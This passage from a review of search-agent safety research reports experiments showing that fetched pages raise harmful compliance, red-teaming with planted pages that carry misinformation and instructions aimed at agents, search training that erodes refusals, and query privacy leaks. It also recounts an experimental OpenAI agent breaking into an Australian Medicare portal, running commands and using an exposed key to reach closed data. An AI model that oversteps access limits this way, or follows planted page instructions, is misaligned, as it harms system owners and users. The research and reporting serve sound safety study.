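- Inline: the page is already in the prompt, followed by the request.
- Inline-Formatted: the same, but with labels that make the page look like the result of a tool call.
- Agent: one message contains a link and the request, and the model fetches the page before answering.
- DEFER: the model fetches the page in response to a harmless first message, and the request comes in a second.

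GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average scores were:

| Model | Control | Inline | Inline-Formatted | Agent | DEFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.83 | 3.09 | 3.22 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 3.03 | 3.22 | 3.45 | 3.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.59 | 2.77 | 3.07 | 2.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 2.64 | 2.43 |
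| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.38 | 2.46 | 2.17 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.09 | 2.05 | 1.78 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| Average of these eight | 1.80 | 2.47 | 2.55 | 2.66 | 2.44 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | not reported | 3.11 | 3.43 | not reported |

The Inline-Formatted scores come from a separate comparison in which some Agent scores were up to 0.10 higher than those shown. Llama's Agent score is also doubtful because 47% of its final outputs in that condition were tool calls instead of answers.

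Most of the harm came from the page itself. Adding it to the prompt raised the average by 0.67 points, and having the model fetch it added another 0.19. The user or the surrounding software supplied the link in every case, so the experiment does not show whether agents choose worse pages than people would. In a separate check without links, eleven models could decide whether to fetch a page. They fetched one for anywhere from 1% (o4-mini) to 85% (Qwen2.5-3B) of harmful requests, but Nawal and colleagues did not score the resulting answers.

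### Is there a commitment bias?

Seven of the eight models gave more harmful output in the Agent condition than in DEFER, and the average increase across all eight was 0.22 points. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to a "commitment bias", in which a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching the page. This would resemble the error Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own action as evidence. Here, the model would be treating its decision to fetch the page as evidence that the request was acceptable.

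They tested two other explanations on six models, using the pages most helpful to the harmful request. DEFER lowered the score by 0.29 points. Adding a harmless exchange before the usual Agent message lowered it by 0.10, so an extra turn of conversation explains at most about a third of the effect. Adding more unrelated questions between the fetch and the request made little further difference, which counts against the idea that the page gradually loses its influence.

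However, the order of the text also differs between the conditions. The harmful request comes before the page in the Agent condition, but after it in DEFER and Inline, whose average scores are almost the same (2.44 and 2.47). The model may refuse less often in the Agent condition because the long page separates the request from the answer. Placing the page after the request without a fetch would help to distinguish this explanation from commitment.

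DEFER also raised the average accuracy of seven models on harmless trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%. An effect of order, or of handling one task at a time, could explain both results, but a reluctance to refuse could not explain the improvement on trivia. The practical case for separating the fetch from the request therefore doesn't depend on which explanation is correct. However, among six commercial models, five were slightly to moderately less harmful with DEFER, while DeepSeek-V3 was more harmful by 0.37 points.

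### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal and colleagues also graded each page by whether it opposed or helped the harmful request. In the Agent condition, the average harm score was 2.91 with the pages that helped most and 2.25 with pages that opposed the request, such as safety warnings. Even the opposing pages raised the average above the 1.80 measured without a page. Unrelated pages did not raise it, with an average of 1.72.

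In one case, Llama-3.1-8B refused to add a false accusation of genocide to a Wikipedia article. But after it fetched a fact-check that debunked the accusation, it wrote the false passage and included citations that did not appear on the page.

The effect probably occurs because a page on the subject prompts the model to use what it already knows, as An and colleagues suggested. Nawal and colleagues tested this on 50 requests for which an opposing page had made Qwen2.5-7B more harmful. The probability that its reply would begin like a refusal fell from 83% without a page to 18% with one. When they replaced the words about the harmful subject but kept the page's warnings, the probability rose to 65%. Because they selected cases in which the effect had occurred, these figures don't measure how common it is.

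The effect also varied widely between models. Opposing pages raised the score by about 0.7 points for the four Qwen models and 0.2 for the other four. For Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found no increase for these two models when the documents were merely on-topic, and Qwen2.5-7B showed an increase in both studies. The two experiments therefore agree on all three models they share, which suggests that susceptibility to safe documents depends on the model.

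Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, and those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. These figures exclude requests for copyrighted text, for which opposing pages lowered the scores of four of the six commercial models by at least 1.75 points.

Checking the pages is a weak defence because they often look harmless. A safety classifier flagged only about a quarter of them. Checking the finished answers worked much better, cutting the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% in the Agent condition and from 24.6% to 3.6% without a page. However, its false-positive rate was 21% to 25% in the Agent condition, compared with 7% to 9% without a page.

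### How training to search affects refusals

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for refusing harmful requests. Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way with two algorithms. The agent's harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT rose from 27.3% to 36.3% with PPO but fell to 20.0% with GRPO, so accuracy training does not always make an agent more harmful in ordinary use.

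Reinforcement learning for search can weaken a model's safeguards in ways that ordinary use does not reveal. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that search-trained models normally still tended to refuse harmful requests and turned them into safe searches. But under a stress test, they refused much less often than the same models before search training, and both their queries and their answers became less safe. The effect appeared in two model families, with both training algorithms, and after as few as 50 training steps. Penalising an internal pattern associated with harmful searches restored safety to its earlier level without reducing accuracy on harmless questions.

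Zhan and colleagues' remedy changes the reward instead. They mixed about 79,000 factual questions with 12,000 harmful requests. For a harmful request, an unsafe answer costs the model 1.5 points, while a safe one earns between 1 and 4 points depending on how helpful it is, for example by explaining the law or suggesting a safer alternative. The model also gains a little for each safe query and loses more for each unsafe one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with PPO:

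| What the training rewards | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Helpfulness of safe answers, StrongREJECT (1 to 4) | StrongREJECT requests searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.24 | 68.6% |
| Accuracy, safe and helpful answers, safe queries | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.65 | 4.9% |
| The same without the reward for queries | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.36 | 27.9% |
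| Accuracy and safe answers only | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.61 | 1.4% |

The last row shows that the reward for safe answers nearly eliminated harmful ones by itself, but the model then mostly gave bare refusals. The other two rewards made its safe answers more useful. Accuracy on three sets of factual questions stayed the same or rose slightly.

The remedy worked less well on the 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 15.0% of the StrongREJECT requests and 48.9% of the disguised ones. The training requests also came from the same collection as the disguised test requests, so other disguises might succeed more often.

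Filtering reduced harmful output less than training did. Blocking the accuracy-trained 7B agent's unsafe queries lowered its rate on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 35.2%. This fits the evidence that much of the harmful content comes from the model's own memory.

### Misleading pages and harmless requests

A search agent can also give a harmful answer to a harmless question if it relies on a bad page. *SafeSearch*, by Dong, Guo and colleagues, automates red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. For each of 300 harmless questions, a language model wrote one unreliable web page, and the testers added it to genuine search results. The pages contained misinformation, hidden advertising, biased claims, dangerous advice, or instructions aimed at the agent. The testers then counted how often the final answer showed the intended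 harm.

The team tested 17 models in three search designs. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 90.5% of runs when it received one fixed search, in 77.8% when it could make up to three searches of its own, and in 57.4% as a deep research agent that planned several rounds of searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches was the safest combination, failing in 4.6% of runs. Misinformation was the hardest problem. GPT-5 resisted every planted instruction when it ran its own searches but remained vulnerable to other kinds of bad pages.

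Much of the advantage of deep research came from searching more. With a limit of nine, GPT-4.1-mini failed in 74% of runs when it chose how many searches to make and in 37% when it had to make all nine. A deep research agent that also had to make nine searches failed in 46% of runs.

However, the test's design favours extra searches because the bad page appears only in the first search's results. Later searches add genuine pages but no more planted ones. On the real web, each new search can also return another unreliable page. Dong, Guo and colleagues classed 4.3% of a sample of 8,933 highly ranked results as coming from content farms or similar sites.

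The failure rates measure how agents respond to a bad page, not how often they encounter one. The rates also depend on case selection, because the team kept only pages that had already misled a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Users might not notice the failures. When a model rated how helpful the answers seemed, the scores were similar with and without the bad page.

Warning the agent that some pages might be unreliable barely helped. Having GPT-4.1-mini check each page before the agent saw it roughly halved the failure rate, although it caught only 44% of the bad pages. Dong, Guo and colleagues describe a gap between models' knowledge and their actions, since the same model could identify some bad pages when asked but followed them when answering. The 44% detection rate suggests that failure to recognise bad pages is also part of the problem, and pages written to avoid detection would be even harder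 to catch.

### Private facts in search queries

Besides the training results described earlier, Gurung and colleagues measured how much six models without special training revealed to an observer who saw only their web queries:

| Model | Tasks fully solved | Runs that leaked a private fact | The same, with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 63.6% | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 34.8% |
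| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 17.9% |

The model that solved the most tasks leaked the least, so an agent does not have to reveal secrets to do this work well. The privacy instruction removed most of Gemma4's remaining leaks but had no effect on StepFun's.

These rates include partial matches and cases in which the observer knew what to look for. When the observer had to state a private fact without being given a question, it got one completely right in 11.7% of Qwen3-4B's runs, and in 0.6% after privacy training. The subject of the research was harder to hide, and the observer could still work it out in 24.2% of runs after privacy training, down from 51.1%.

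Training for accuracy alone also increased leaks in two other models. Gemma-3-4B's leak rate rose from 0.7% to 18.8%, largely because the untrained model hardly searched the web. With privacy training, the rate fell to 3.7% and the model solved slightly more tasks. For Qwen3-4B, adding a filter that deleted every name from the queries lowered the leak rate from 6.5% to 1.1%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 58.1% to 52.6%.

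The documents described only three invented companies. One language model both chose which facts counted as private and judged most of the leaks, and nobody checked whether people would consider the same facts sensitive.

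## Audits and incident reports from systems in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions and often the documents or patients. People who study AI systems on the live internet give up much of that control, but they can find problems that no experimenter thought to set up. Their evidence comes from outside audits of finished answers, developers' records of how people use their agents, and incident reports.

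### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

News is hard for AI assistants because the facts may have changed since the model's training ended. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* presents one of the largest international audits of how assistants handle news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published it in October 2025 after working with the BBC and other members.

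Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. Their journalists scored more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant kept opinion separate from fact. These are the shares of answers with problems:

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
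| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| Major accuracy issue | 20% |

The first figure comes from a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals. Sourcing issues were missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, such as an assistant crediting a broadcaster with a false claim. Accuracy issues included invented details and outdated information. The last two shares add up to 51%, so at least 6% of the answers had both kinds of issue.

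EBU (2025) reported that 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant issue, more than double the share for the other assistants. Sourcing was the main reason. According to EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. If each assistant supplied about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35% for significant issues of any kind and 17% for sourcing. The overall figure of 45% is therefore too low for Gemini and too high for the other three.

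All four products can search the web, but the journalists scored only the answers, not the searches. An outdated answer may mean that the assistant didn't search, that it found only old pages, or that it found a new page and didn't use it. The broadcasters also had no version of each assistant without search for comparison. A model without search has no information about events after its training, so it would probably have done worse on many of these questions. The audit shows how often products with search still fail, but OpenAI's tests with browsing on and off are better evidence of the effect of search.

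The 31% is also hard to compare with benchmark results, which often count claims instead of whole answers. If each answer makes ten sourced claims, and every claim has an independent 3.6% chance of a sourcing fault, about 31% of answers will contain at least one fault.

The broadcasters' sourcing figure also counts missing attributions, so it doesn't show how often a cited page fails to support a claim. Fan and colleagues' HalluHard benchmark measured such failures separately and found them in about half of GPT-5.2's claims about research papers, even with search. The share is probably lower for everyday news, since HalluHard's questions are harder. But both results give readers reason to open a cited page before relying on it.

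The assistants were improving. In a BBC study published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues. ASIS gives a corresponding figure of 37% for the later audit. An outsider can't tell whether better models, better search or other product changes caused the drop. The EBU and BBC nevertheless concluded that assistants were "still not a reliable way to access and consume news". OpenAI and Google have released several new models since October 2025, so the audit's percentages may not apply to their current products.

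These errors already affect many people. The EBU cites a 2025 Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of people who get news online, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants for news.

### Questions and interruptions in real use

Auditors usually see only the answers, but a developer can also see when an agent asks its user a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, an agent that writes software, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code gathers information by reading files, running programs and asking its user questions.

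Anthropic divides each session into turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025.

Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its questions also increased faster with task complexity than users' interruptions did. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without their approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

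The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
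| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About half of the agent's stops were to request facts or access, and about half were to ask the user for a decision. Most of the experiments on asking questions covered only requests of the first kind, where the user or simulator already has the answer. A programmer who has to choose between two designs may not have a preference until the agent describes them.

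The right-hand side of the table suggests that the agent sometimes asked too little. If 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and experienced users interrupted 9% of turns, then about 3% of their turns were interrupted for this reason. A well-timed question might have prevented some of these interruptions, but not those in which the user was correcting a plain mistake. The 3% leaves out users who waited until the end of a turn to correct the agent.

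A value-of-information rule would usually recommend asking more often on harder tasks, since more is unknown and a wrong guess wastes more work. But an agent can double its questions on hard tasks and still ask too few. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The figures don't show whether asking questions improved the outcomes of those sessions.

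These results seem to conflict with InteractComp, where GPT-5 asked too few questions. Training may explain much of the difference, since Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. Programmers can also answer in their own words, which InteractComp's simulated user could not do.

The closest measure to an error rate in Anthropic's data is Claude Code's success rate when used by the company's own staff. Between August and December 2025, that rate doubled on their most difficult tasks, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic doesn't give the success rate itself, and Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Better models, more practised users or a change in the tasks could each have contributed to these changes.

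Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built, nearly half of them for software engineering. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a third of all runs with 50 calls would include at least one such action. The true share is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. Anthropic can't measure it because it can't reliably link a customer's separate calls into runs.

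A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when it didn't. People therefore seem to supervise individual steps least on the tasks where an agent has the most choices.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

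In June 2026, an OpenAI agent searching the live internet for a health statistic broke into an Australian government website. The agent was an unreleased experimental model in training and evaluation, and it lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public models.

*How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's account, and *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes it at length. OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The company uses many such tasks to teach models to find and analyse public information, and it intended the agent to use published statistics. The agent had difficulty finding the figure.

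Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which provides figures about Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got into parts of the system that were closed to the public, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. According to OpenAI, the agent was still trying to find the figure it had originally sought.

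OpenAI's review also identified activity at three other organisations, as Gibson reports:

- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and their attempts to get past access controls failed.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve system settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
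- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime map, whose server also returned technical settings and logs.

The four cases range from ordinary downloading to a break-in. In the cases between these extremes, a website made more data available than its owner may have intended. An agent that requests data directly can retrieve such material without detecting that it has gone beyond what the owner meant to allow. A pipeline that reads only the results of one search is much less likely to do this.

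OpenAI documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used an email address meant for security tips from the public, and agency staff first saw the message the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* by the prime minister's department (PM&C) judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The government has since announced plans for an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

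The direct harm appears to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes acting prime minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had accessed aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. OpenAI also found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

Other details are less certain. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but it later listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Marles said that the system had not been "in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the agent running commands and writing files. When he spoke, a government taskforce had not yet determined whether the breach was illegal. It is unclear whether the agent recognised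 that it lacked permission.

### What the breach adds to the experiments

The breach involved the kind of persistence that helps agents in experiments. In GSM-Agent, the most accurate models tended to be those that returned to a source after a failed search, but they were allowed to read every document in the collection. Some sources on the live internet are off limits, so an agent that has learned to keep looking also has to recognise those sources and treat "I could not find this figure" as an acceptable result.

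Training may not teach a model to prefer a published table to a file from a closed server. If the reward depends only on the final answer, as in Search-R1, the model isn't rewarded for choosing the table. Gibson's quotations from OpenAI don't describe how the company rewarded its model, so the reward is only a possible cause.

Most of the experiments on harmful output would not have revealed the problem, because they used either a harmful request or a bad page that someone had planted. Here the request was harmless, no attacker was involved, and a correct answer would have been a single harmless number. A reviewer who saw only the spending figure would have had no reason to object. Gurung and colleagues' privacy tests come closest, since their agents also had legitimate tasks and did harm through their queries.

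The breach is clear evidence that active gathering adds a kind of risk that answering from memory does not, because a model without tools could have given a wrong figure but could not have entered the server. It is much weaker evidence of how large that risk is in released products, which have more safeguards than this model had.

### How often such incidents happen

The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The breach was discovered only because OpenAI began checking its earlier records after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that never checked could have had similar incidents without anyone knowing, so the number of reports depends partly on how thoroughly each company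 has looked. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet expects more incidents and refers to comparable ones outside Australia that OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed.

Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to calculate a rate, because that also requires the number of runs in which an incident could have happened. According to Information Age, OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Suppose a review of two billion runs found 20 serious incidents, or one in 100 million. Many of those runs might have had no internet access, or an answer that was easy to find. The rate could be far higher among agents that had access to the live internet and were struggling to find an answer.

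Testing before release would probably miss events this rare. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100 million, a developer would need about 300 million representative runs without an incident. At that rate, a company running ten million such agents a day would expect an incident about every ten days. Developers therefore have a practical reason to restrict what an agent can access and to monitor its queries while it works. Gibson reports that OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

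PM&C recommends that the Australian government consider making it mandatory to report AI safety incidents within a set time. This would make the count of incidents more complete. Calculating an incident rate would also require developers to report how thoroughly they had searched the records and how many runs had access to the live internet.
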